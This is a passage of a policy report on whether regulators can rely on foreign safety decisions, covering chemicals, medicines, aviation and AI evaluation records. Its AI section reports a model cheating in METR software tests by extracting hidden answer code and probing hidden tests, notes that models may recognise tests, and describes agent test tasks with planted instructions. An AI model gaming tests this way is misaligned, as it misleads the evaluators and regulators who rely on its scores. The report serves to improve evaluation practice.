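The EU applies the same limit of 0.1 micrograms per litre to almost every pesticide, however toxic it is, so its stricter limit for atrazine doesn't show that European scientists consider the chemical far more poisonous than American scientists do. European governments adopted the figure in 1980 because they wanted drinking water to contain no pesticides at all, and 0.1 was roughly the smallest amount that laboratories could detect. The American limit is based on an estimate of how much atrazine a person could drink over a lifetime without harm. The World Health Organization makes the same kind of estimate, but its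 guideline of 100 micrograms per litre for atrazine and its close breakdown products is much higher than the American limit. Experts can therefore give very different answers to the same health question, but the European and American limits differ because they were set for different purposes.

The Commission refused to approve atrazine because monitoring had not shown that concentrations in groundwater would stay below 0.1 micrograms per litre over large areas. But exposure alone would have given the Americans at least as strong a reason to act, since rivers in their maize-growing states often contain more than that. The two sides differed mainly in how much atrazine they would tolerate in their water. Arguably, the European limit reflects only a view that pesticides don't belong in drinking water, rather than a tolerance for risk, but either would be a value judgement.

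The 2003 plan had no way to resolve this kind of disagreement. It compared uses and volumes, which are rough measures of exposure, and assumed that two countries with the same exposure would want the same decision. If the EU and the United States had applied such a rule to atrazine, one of them would have had to give up its own water policy.

### The 2026 proposal in the US Congress

Republicans in the US House revived the idea of accepting foreign decisions in January 2026, when they released a draft bill to amend the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals. Under the existing law, a company must notify the EPA before it makes a new chemical, and the agency has 90 days to decide whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk.

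The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would let the EPA exempt a company from that notification and review. The company would have to apply and show, to the agency's satisfaction, that a competent regulator in another OECD country had approved the making, processing, distribution, use and disposal of the chemical. The approval would have to cover the "specific conditions of use" in the application, so permission to use a solvent in sealed factory equipment would not cover its use in a household cleaner. The EPA would then have to start from a rebuttable presumption that the approved uses, under the foreign regulator's restrictions, pose no unreasonable risk, including to groups that are especially exposed or susceptible. The EPA could still refuse, because the presumption is rebuttable and the draft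 provides only that the agency "may" grant an exemption.

Hill Heat's *Chemicals in Commerce* (2026), a page about the hearing on the draft, describes the exemption as covering chemicals made in the United States but not imports, and as requiring the American manufacturer to follow the other country's restrictions. But the bill mentions those restrictions only in the sentence about the presumption, which doesn't expressly require the manufacturer to obey them. This gap would matter a good deal if the foreign regulator thought a chemical safe only because workers wore respirators.

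In *TSCA Modernization Legislation* (2026), IHMM, a professional body for people who handle hazardous materials, interprets the provision as conditional reliance, not an automatic pass. That seems legally right, but in practice the presumption would push the EPA to defer. An overworked EPA could grant an exemption without forming its own view of the risk, and the agency is short of staff. Michal Freedhoff, who ran its chemical safety office under President Biden, testified that about a quarter of EPA staff had left in the past year, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026).

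It is also unclear which foreign approvals would count. Under REACH, companies register their chemicals and carry much of the responsibility for assessing the risks. If registration doesn't count as "approval" by a regulator, the exemption would do little for most chemicals on the European market and would mainly help those from countries such as Canada, Japan and Australia.

Industry's main complaint is delay. Bergeson, Engler and colleagues (2026), who work at a law firm, summarised the testimony from 22 January in *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA*. Engler later testified to the Senate for an industry coalition. Kimberly Wise White of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, said that more than 80% of active reviews had passed the 90-day deadline and 60% had been pending for over a year. She argued that accepting OECD countries'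 approvals would let the EPA concentrate on completely new kinds of chemistry. Canada made much the same argument for MAN in 2004. John Carey of the chemical maker dsm-firmenich said that companies sent the EPA 593 notifications of new chemicals in 2015 but only 154 in 2025. The exemption could help only chemicals that already had a foreign approval, and neither witness's figures show how many of the delayed or missing chemicals had one.

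Democrats disputed the cause of the delays. In Bergeson & Campbell's *Environment Hearing* (2026), a transcript of the session, Representative Paul Tonko says that the EPA often has to wait for manufacturers to supply information, and Representative Frank Pallone wants Congress to give the agency enough resources first. Engler told the Senate committee in March that the problem was ambiguous wording in the 2016 version of the law, not missing data. He thinks this wording leads the EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals.

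The exemption's effect depends largely on whether the EPA is slower than its foreign counterparts or stricter. If it usually reaches the same answer two years later, the exemption would save time with little loss of safety. If it is stricter, the exemption would make the United States accept other countries' tolerance for risk. Some industry testimony suggests that it is stricter. Dimitri Karakitsos, a lawyer who helped write the 2016 amendments as a Senate staffer, told the House hearing that the EPA sometimes used unrealistic hazard values and so proposed rules far more cautious than those of European regulators. On new chemicals, Wise White said the agency had found an unreasonable risk in every one it had reviewed since 2016, while Tracey Woodruff, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, said it had approved the overwhelming majority. Both can be roughly right, because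 the EPA can approve a chemical with restrictions. An exemption might then mainly replace American restrictions with foreign ones, or remove them.

Doa and Schweer oppose the proposal, arguing that a chemical's risk depends on how Americans make and use it, and that a mistake would harm workers and people who live near chemical plants. Their case is strongest against automatic acceptance, but the draft lets the EPA refuse. To overturn the presumption, however, the agency would need evidence that exposure was worse in the United States, and the exemption could release the company from filing the notification that normally supplies such evidence. How much this would matter depends on how much information the EPA required in the application.

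The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked in its *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* (2026) that approvals from American agencies carry at least as much weight as foreign approvals for the same conditions of use. The request seems reasonable with respect to exposure, since an American agency has presumably looked at American conditions, but that agency may have been answering a different question about the chemical.

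The House draft has not become law. The chairman of the House subcommittee said at the January hearing that he planned to revise and introduce it. *Proposed TSCA Amendments*, which compares it with a separate Senate draft, noted after the Senate's March hearing that nobody had formally introduced either. No Democrat at the March hearing fully supported the Senate draft. In September, Congress extended the EPA's power to charge companies fees until 11 December and put off the amendments, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) predicted that the outgoing Congress might renew the fees but would probably not change the substance of the law, and that anything more ambitious would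 need support from both parties.

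## Foreign safety decisions in medicines and aviation

Chemicals regulators share test data and some hazard assessments, but each country still makes its own decisions. Medicines and aviation regulators go further. The British medicines regulator can approve a drug within 60 days if a trusted regulator abroad has already approved it, and the European aviation regulator certifies American airliners without rechecking most of the American work. Countries can therefore rely on each other's safety judgements as well as data, at least under some conditions. The cases of an Alzheimer's drug and two plane crashes suggest what those conditions are.

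### Reliance and recognition

The World Health Organization (WHO) encourages medicines regulators to use each other's work, since few of them have the staff to evaluate every new drug from scratch. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) argues that doing so frees up a national authority's resources for work that foreign regulators can't do for it, such as monitoring side effects after a drug goes on sale and overseeing local manufacturers. Medical device regulators face the same shortage of resources, and their international forum, IMDRF (2026), has issued guidance that builds on WHO's.

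WHO distinguishes reliance from recognition. A regulator that relies on a foreign assessment gives it "significant weight" (Sillo 2024, WHO presentation) but still makes its own decision. Under recognition, it accepts the foreign decision itself. WHO expects the regulator to have evidence beforehand that a product meeting the foreign requirements will also meet its own, so recognition depends on first comparing the two countries' standards.

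EU countries routinely recognise each other's medicine approvals. Once one member state has approved a medicine, the company can ask others to recognise the approval, and those states can object only if they see a potential serious risk to public health. But EU countries share the same medicines law and a procedure for settling disputes. Britain no longer shares these with them, and never shared them with Japan or the United States.

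### The UK's International Recognition Procedure

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened its International Recognition Procedure on 1 January 2024. Despite its name, the procedure is reliance in WHO's sense, because the MHRA does its own targeted assessment and can reject an application if it finds the evidence too weak. This is less automatic than the "rapid, often near automatic sign-off" that the finance minister, Jeremy Hunt, promised in 2023 for products that trusted regulators had authorised, according to RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists.

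The September 2025 version of MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* accepts approvals from the European Medicines Agency and from the national regulators of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and EU member states. The foreign regulator must have done a full review itself rather than relying on another country's assessment. This prevents a chain of approvals in which only the first regulator has studied the evidence. The procedure accepts conditional approvals but not emergency ones.

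Suppose Health Canada approved a new tablet last year, and the company now wants to sell it in Britain. The company sends the MHRA the application that Health Canada reviewed, with a list of any changes. It also sends every version of Health Canada's assessment reports, the regulator's questions, the company's answers and summaries of their meetings. The MHRA requires these files to be complete, in English and unredacted except for personal information, so it can see Health Canada's concerns as well as its conclusions. The company must also disclose whether any other regulator on the MHRA's list has refused the product, and why.

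The MHRA works to a 60-day timetable in straightforward cases, where the foreign approval must be less than two years old and the manufacturing process must be the same. Other applications get 110 days, and the approval can be up to ten years old. The longer timetable applies if the drug has a first-in-class active ingredient, if its main trials had no comparison group, if there is newer clinical data than the foreign regulator saw, or if the drug needs special safety measures in Britain. It also applies if the foreign regulator relied on a scientific guideline that the MHRA has not adopted. In most of these cases the foreign conclusion is less certain or less likely to hold in Britain.

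On the longer timetable, the MHRA can pause the timetable at day 70 for up to 60 days while the company answers questions. It can also consult the Commission on Human Medicines, its independent expert advisers. If major objections remain at day 110, the application moves to the ordinary 210-day national timetable. On every route, the MHRA still requires proof that each factory meets its manufacturing standards, and a plan for managing the drug's risks.

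Tasneem Fatima Keshavji, who heads the procedure, says in Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* that companies starting from a European Medicines Agency approval can expect an answer in 60 days, while others may wait longer. This is probably because British rules still resemble the EU's. The MHRA even asks for the application in the EU's format. It revised the procedure in July 2026, and companies now get one chance to correct an application that fails the initial checks, according to the Cell and Gene Therapy Catapult, a British research organisation.

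The MHRA's guidance doesn't give figures on how often the agency refuses an application or moves it to a slower timetable. Such figures would help show how close the procedure comes to deference in practice.

The procedure also gives approvals more weight than refusals. A company with several foreign approvals can choose which one to cite, and a refusal elsewhere doesn't disqualify the drug. If the MHRA gave little weight to those refusals, Britain would tend to adopt the judgement of whichever accepted regulator was most lenient.

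### Lecanemab

Regulators on the MHRA's list disagreed about lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Leqembi. The manufacturer, Eisai, applied for approval in Britain in May 2023, before the recognition procedure existed, so the MHRA did not use that procedure to start from a foreign approval.

Lecanemab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Its main trial enrolled 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, meaning mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Researchers randomly assigned 898 of them to an infusion of the drug every two weeks and 897 to a placebo, according to *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease*. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was getting which. The main measure was a dementia rating from 0 to 18, with higher scores meaning greater impairment.

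Both groups got worse over 18 months, with scores rising by 1.66 points on placebo and 1.21 on lecanemab, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer's Disease* (2023) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.67 points, so the drug almost certainly slowed the decline somewhat. According to the *Australian Public Assessment Report for Leqembi* (2025), from Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), patients on placebo reached the treated group's final level about 5.3 months earlier.

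The main danger of lecanemab is swelling or bleeding in the brain. Scans found swelling in 12.6% of patients on lecanemab and 1.7% on placebo, and small bleeds in 17.3% and 9.0%. Most of these patients had no symptoms. But six patients on lecanemab had large bleeds, compared with two on placebo. In the follow-up study, in which everyone received the drug, two patients died with brain haemorrhages.

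The risk depends heavily on a gene variant called ApoE4, which also makes Alzheimer's more likely. Among patients on lecanemab, swelling occurred in 5.4% of those without the variant, 10.9% of those with one copy and 32.6% of those with two.

| Date | Regulator | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2023 | US | Approves early, on evidence that the drug reduces plaques |
| 6 July 2023 | US | Gives full approval for early Alzheimer's, with no restriction by gene |
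| 25 July 2024 | EU | Recommends refusal |
| 22 August 2024 | UK | Approves for patients with no copy or one copy of ApoE4 |
| 1 October 2024 | Australia | Refuses |
| 14 November 2024 | EU | Recommends approval for patients with no copy or one copy |
| February 2025 | Australia | Upholds its refusal |
| 23 September 2025 | Australia | Approves for patients with no copy or one copy |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Leqembi full approval because it concluded that the trial had verified a clinical benefit. Its outside advisers had backed approval unanimously, although safety was their main concern, according to Alzforum's *FDA Grants Traditional Approval to Leqembi* (2023). The FDA dealt with the risk of swelling and bleeding mainly through a prominent boxed warning, which left the choice to doctors and patients.

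A year later, the European Medicines Agency's experts considered the same 0.45-point benefit too small to outweigh the risk of serious side effects. The agency's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024) also cites the higher risk in people with ApoE4 as a particular concern. Four weeks after the refusal, the MHRA approved the drug. The Commission on Human Medicines had advised that the benefits outweighed the risks in patients with one or no copies of ApoE4, but not in those with two (European Pharmaceutical Review, *Alzheimer's drug milestone bittersweet for certain patients*).

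The EU reversed its decision after Eisai proposed the same restriction and reanalysed the trial without the 274 patients who had two copies. In the remaining 1,521, the share of treated patients with swelling fell to 8.9%, and the difference from placebo was 0.53 points. The European Medicines Agency's *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024) makes approval conditional on a controlled access programme, regular brain scans and further safety studies. Before authorising the drug in April 2025, the European Commission, which takes the formal decision, asked the agency to consider new safety information.

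In Australia, the TGA official responsible for the decision first thought that the benefit shown in the same trial, though small, would matter to patients. The TGA's expert committee disagreed, citing research suggesting that a patient's score needs to change by about 1 to 1.6 points for the difference to be clinically important. Eisai replied that such thresholds describe changes in individual patients and shouldn't apply to a difference between group averages. That is a serious objection, because an average difference of 0.45 points could conceal a larger benefit for some patients and none for others. But the official found the committee more persuasive and refused approval.

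When Eisai asked for a review, the TGA offered to approve lecanemab for patients without ApoE4, but Eisai declined because the group was too narrow. By then the TGA accepted that the drug worked in patients with one copy of ApoE4, but not that it was safe enough for them. Eisai took the case to a tribunal and proposed further safeguards, including a check after 18 months on whether the patient's disease had progressed too far, according to TGA (2025). The TGA decided that these proposals resolved its concerns.

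Differences in local conditions explain little of this disagreement. The TGA noted that frequent infusions and scans would be hard on patients in remote areas, but it refused mainly because it thought the benefit too small for the risk. Europe, Britain and Australia eventually settled on the same group of patients, so part of the dispute was about how to restrict the drug, which discussion with the company could resolve. The American approval remained broader. In August 2024, a country that deferred to the FDA would have allowed lecanemab for patients with two copies, one that deferred to the MHRA would have excluded them, and one that deferred to the European agency would have refused the drug for everyone.

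The choice of regulator would have mattered in Britain too under the recognition procedure. Under its current rules, a company should not apply for a use that differs in scope from the one the foreign regulator approved. If Eisai had cited the American approval, it would normally have had to include patients with two copies in its application, although the MHRA's advisers thought the risks too great for them.

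### How the US and EU validate each other's aircraft

A regulator must certify that a new airliner design meets safety rules before airlines can fly it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American designs, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies European ones. Each must also issue its own certificate for a design the other has certified before the airlines it oversees can use the aircraft. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the second regulator validates the first one's work instead of starting again.

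How much the second regulator checks depends on what the first regulator approved. It accepts many minor changes and repairs without issuing its own approval. For larger but routine changes, it issues its own approval without a technical review. It does review a completely new airliner, but concentrates on new technology, exemptions, unusual uses, and points where American and European rules differ significantly. On other matters, it normally accepts the first regulator's finding that the design complies.

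EASA therefore defers to the FAA on much of an American aircraft, and the FAA does the same for a European one, because their design rules allow nearly the same level of risk. For large airliners, both regulators expect any catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. When the FAA finds that a system meets this standard, it has in effect applied Europe's risk tolerance as well as its own. Medicines regulators had no comparable agreement on how much brain swelling was acceptable for a benefit of half a point on a dementia scale.

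### What the Boeing 737 MAX showed

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

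Foreign regulators that validated the aircraft had accepted the FAA's finding that its flight controls were safe. But the FAA had not fully understood those controls. It had delegated much of the detailed approval work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, and Boeing had made MCAS about four times as powerful during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded in October 2019 that separate groups had received fragments of information about MCAS and that nobody had evaluated the system as a whole. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements. As a result, most airlines' pilot manuals didn't describe MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

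After the first crash, other regulators largely followed the FAA, which told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public learned of this estimate only at a congressional hearing a year later, and it is unclear whether any foreign regulator had seen it when it decided to keep the planes in service.

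After the second 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, foreign regulators stopped following the FAA. China's regulator grounded the MAX on 11 March, before any other national aviation authority, and Indonesia's did so later that day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and EASA acted on 12 March, while the FAA still maintained that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada and then the United States followed on 13 March, after new satellite data suggested that the two flights that crashed had behaved similarly.

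EASA then took back much of the work it would normally have left to the FAA. It insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself and on a review of the flight controls that went well beyond MCAS. It also wanted an adequate explanation of both accidents and proper training for pilots. Its own pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA let the MAX return to service that November, but EASA waited until January 2021.

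EASA reached nearly the same answer as the FAA, except that it let pilots silence a false stall warning by cutting power to the device that shakes the control column, and it temporarily banned the use of the autopilot for some high-precision approaches. EASA could not have known that the new American assessment was sound without doing much of this work, even if the ten extra weeks changed little. Its involvement also gave both the FAA and Boeing a reason to be thorough.

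### What deference rested on

British medicines approval and transatlantic aircraft certification have four supports in common, though in different forms.

| | UK medicines procedure | US–EU aircraft certification |
|---|---|---|
| Similar standards | A foreign approval that used a guideline Britain has not adopted gets a longer review | Nearly the same design rules, with closer review where they differ |
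| Experience of the other regulator | A fixed list of trusted regulators | Decades of joint work, with checks on each other's systems |
| Access to files | The company supplies the full foreign assessment and correspondence | The second regulator can request files but normally studies only selected topics |
| Right to withdraw | The MHRA can refuse an application or suspend a licence later | Either regulator can ground an aircraft in its own territory |

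The 737 MAX is the clearest case of a foreign regulator lacking information it needed. EASA could have asked for more files, but a regulator has little reason to ask about a system that nobody has identified as dangerous. Document rules like the MHRA's would have shown EASA the disagreements within the FAA, but even the complete FAA file would have lacked facts that Boeing knew and the FAA did not.

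EASA's long experience with the FAA also became a poor guide, because EASA was partly trusting Boeing's employees and had not examined how well the FAA supervised them. The MHRA requires a full review by the foreign regulator, which is meant to prevent a similar problem, though medicines regulators also depend on company data.

The shared standards were mostly adequate, since a properly assessed MCAS should not have passed them. But both regulators allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would recognise certain faults and respond correctly within seconds. The crews of the two flights faced several alarms at once, and neither recovered the aircraft. If EASA had repeated the FAA's analysis with the same assumption, it might well have made the same mistake.

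The right to withdraw did work, and foreign regulators used it before the FAA acted. But they used it only after the second crash, because until then they had mostly relied on the FAA to judge whether the first crash was a reason to stop flying.

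## What makes AI test data usable in another country

A regulator that receives only the score from a foreign AI test learns very little, because the same model can score very differently depending on how testers set up the test and count the results. The MHRA asks for the whole foreign file on a medicine. Similarly, an AI regulator would need the records from which the testers calculated the score.

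### How much a score depends on the testers' choices

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. It reports results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The model cheated repeatedly. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and on another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would decide its grade. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

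The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given, as the figure is far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

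The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. The interval in the middle row is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

Each way of counting can make sense. Someone testing for programming skill would count a copied answer as a failure, because the model hasn't shown that it can write the software. Someone worried about hacking might count the same attempt as a success, because getting at hidden files is part of what hackers do.

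The same problem could arise in the invented network test from the start of this report. Suppose the logs show that in two of the seven successful attempts, the model used a password file the testers had left behind by accident. Country A could count those attempts as successes (seven in ten, or 70%), count them as failures (five in ten, or 50%) or leave them out (five in eight, or about 63%). Country B can make its own choice if it has the logs, but if it has only the 70% figure, it is accepting A's choice, probably without knowing that A made one.

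Test results also depend on the harness, the program that connects a model to a test and controls what input the model gets, what actions it can take and how much memory it has. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, but the higher one is more useful to a regulator who wants to know what the model can do for someone with good tools.

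Results can also change between versions of one model. AISI ran a simulated cyberattack with two checkpoints (versions saved at different times) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. The later version may well be better at hacking, but ten attempts each are too few to establish that. If two equally capable versions finished nine of 20 attempts between them, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time.

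### What the record should contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting developers' chemical and biological tests, is a good starting point for deciding what B should ask for. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A report can meet each of its 28 criteria fully, partly or not at all. Government institutes have since issued broader advice. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

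B would need at least the following:

| Item in the record | Why B needs it | On STREAM's checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The developer may offer a different version in B | Yes |
| Safeguards on or off | A low score may show only that the filters worked | Yes |
| Elicitation, including tools and budget | Poor prompts or a small budget can hide an ability | Yes, in general terms |
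| Number of attempts | Attackers can try again after a failure | Yes |
| Full transcripts | B can look for errors and recount the results | No |
| Scoring rules | Partial or disallowed successes may count or not | Yes |
| Uncertainty | A small difference may be chance | Yes |
| Signs of cheating | The score may not reflect the ability in question | No |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | It may behave differently in real use | No |

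NAAIMES advises testers to record a model's hosting company as well as its version, because different companies may host the same model with different limits on how much text it can handle, or in a compressed form that is cheaper to run and less capable. NAAIMES also suggests running a small trial first to see whether the scores roughly match published ones, since a faulty installation can make a model look weaker than it is.

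Testers should also record any attempts to get around the safeguards and how well those attempts worked. Ideally, B would get results with the safeguards on and off. The results with them off show roughly what an attacker could do after defeating them, and comparing the two sets shows how much the safeguards help.

The number of attempts affects the score as well as its precision. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task, each independent of the others. Its average score is 10%. But its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is much higher:

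1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Testers use both measures, and both are correct. The 65% matters to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and the 10% to one whose first failure would expose the attack. If A reports 65% without explaining that it covers repeated tries, B might read it as the rate for a single try and think the model nearly always succeeds within a few tries.

Elicitation needs the longest entry in the record. NAAIMES recommends that testers split the tasks into three separate groups: a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for improving the prompts and settings, and the rest for the final score. Otherwise the prompts may be tailored to the tasks used for scoring, and the score may overstate what the model can do on other tasks. Testers should also record the settings they tried and rejected, so that B can tell whether a low score followed a serious or a cursory attempt to bring out the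 ability.

The transcripts should show everything the model received, wrote and did. If another AI model graded the answers, as often happens, B needs the transcripts of the grading too. B also needs the exact version of the test code, because the transcripts may be impossible to interpret later without it.

Test recognition is the hardest item to cover. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested, and testers can report how often this happens. But NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and researchers have no established way to measure that. If testers report no signs of recognition, B should treat this as weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test, and ask how they looked for signs.

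STREAM covers most of these items, but it is meant to help outsiders judge one published report, not to let a regulator redo the analysis. Its checklist leaves out full transcripts and signs of cheating or test recognition. It does include other things B would want, such as human experts' scores, the results that would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out, and whether the testers set those limits before seeing the scores. A report can meet every criterion and still describe a bad test, because STREAM assesses only the reporting.

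### What developers have actually reported

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria the researchers counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question or full details of elicitation, or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

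One of their examples shows how a missing detail can mislead a foreign regulator. OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 a virology test in which each question had one correct answer. Both models scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick out every correct answer. When SecureBio used that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did nothing improper, since it had named the format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. But a foreign regulator would have needed to know that the easier format might not distinguish between the two models.

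Reporting may have improved since then, but the problem extends well beyond three companies. *Evaluation Cards*, which describes a tool that tracks 101,843 results for 5,816 models, found that developers, leaderboards and researchers use incompatible formats and leave out information readers need to interpret the scores.

### What happened when institutes tested the same model

The network has run joint tests since 2024, when it was still called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. These tests are the closest thing to an experiment on whether one government could reproduce another's results.

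In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results. The institutes wanted to compare testing methods, so they chose public tests that were mostly too easy to reveal much about the model.

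Three national institutes tested the same model on a set of primary-school maths problems. Singapore's measured 89.9% accuracy, Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%, though all three had given the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. They shared their code, read each other's transcripts and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different methods to extract its final answers. After these differences were fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

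The teams also got different scores on a reading test, because they had deliberately varied their prompts to see how much it mattered. The American team scored 82.7 out of 100, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. The Americans had let the model reason step by step and had spent extra time writing detailed instructions. The others used basic instructions and no step-by-step reasoning, and Singapore also supplied four examples. None of the teams had made a mistake that debugging could fix, so the network suggested reporting how performance varies across prompts.

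The institutes were on friendly terms, met every week and used maths problems with one right answer each, but they still needed one another's code and transcripts to explain the gap in their scores. A regulator that received only a finished report would probably not have found the cause. In a simulated cyberattack, such differences can go unnoticed in many more places.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the network's next exercise, which examined testing in different languages, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), covers how well safeguards worked, how good the model's refusals were and how well evaluators graded the answers. It has separate studies of nine languages, including Cantonese,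 Swahili and Telugu. This matters for B because a filter that stops a dangerous request in English may miss the same request in B's language. In the earlier Llama exercise, the American institute found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

A third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led tests on cybersecurity. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Nine members took part, but the United States was not among those listed.

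The institutes assembled 158 test tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, from seven public collections and a new Kenyan one. Some were outright requests for the agent to do something harmful. In others, the agent had a harmless job, such as reading a file, but the file contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. Some of the leak tasks were just vague, such as a request to send information to a person who shared a name with someone else. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, and Singapore ran the tests on two models. Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and then people graded it too.

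The scoring rules in this exercise included a judgement about what "safe" means. When someone had planted a harmful instruction, an agent that refused the whole job failed, even though no harm resulted. That is sensible if the aim is an assistant that is both useful and safe. But a regulator concerned only with harm would pass the agent, and could get a different pass rate from the same transcripts.

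The exercise also compared the AI graders with human graders, who could see the AI graders' verdicts while they worked. This may have made the two groups agree more than they would have independently. Seah and colleagues identify the tested models only as Model A and Model B, so no regulator could use the results to assess a particular product. The institutes wanted to learn how to test agents, not to assess products. The network's joint exercises have therefore mostly improved methods and have not yet produced records for regulators to use.

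### What the institutes agree on

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published their conclusions the following February in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed on eight points:

- Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough that, in principle, others could repeat the test.
- They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly.
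- They should check the results for errors, for instance by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each test separately, including how they elicited the model's abilities.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Testers should report uncertainty and make the test resemble real use.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

The members left five questions open. They disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and they had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what testers with little money should do first, how to test whole AI systems (a model together with its tools and filters), or what information testers should share. The last question causes the most difficulty for accepting foreign data, because institutes can agree that others should be able to repeat a test and still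 refuse to share the information needed to repeat it.

The American account of the meeting was more cautious. NIST (2026) called the consensus "preliminary" and added that the US centre would continue to advocate for American interests in the network.

The July guidance gives detailed advice on the agreed points, but it covers only tests that software can grade, mainly sets of questions. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. A regulator worried about hacking or weapons would want most of those. Much of the advice also applies to agents, though, and after a meeting in Seoul the members said they would give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). All of this is advice, so no member has to accept another's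 results, even if the testers followed all of it.

### Who would check the evaluators

Whether countries accept each other's chemical test data depends on shared test methods, Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) and inspections. AI testing has shared advice on methods and a voluntary standard for evaluators, but apparently no inspections that other countries have agreed to trust.

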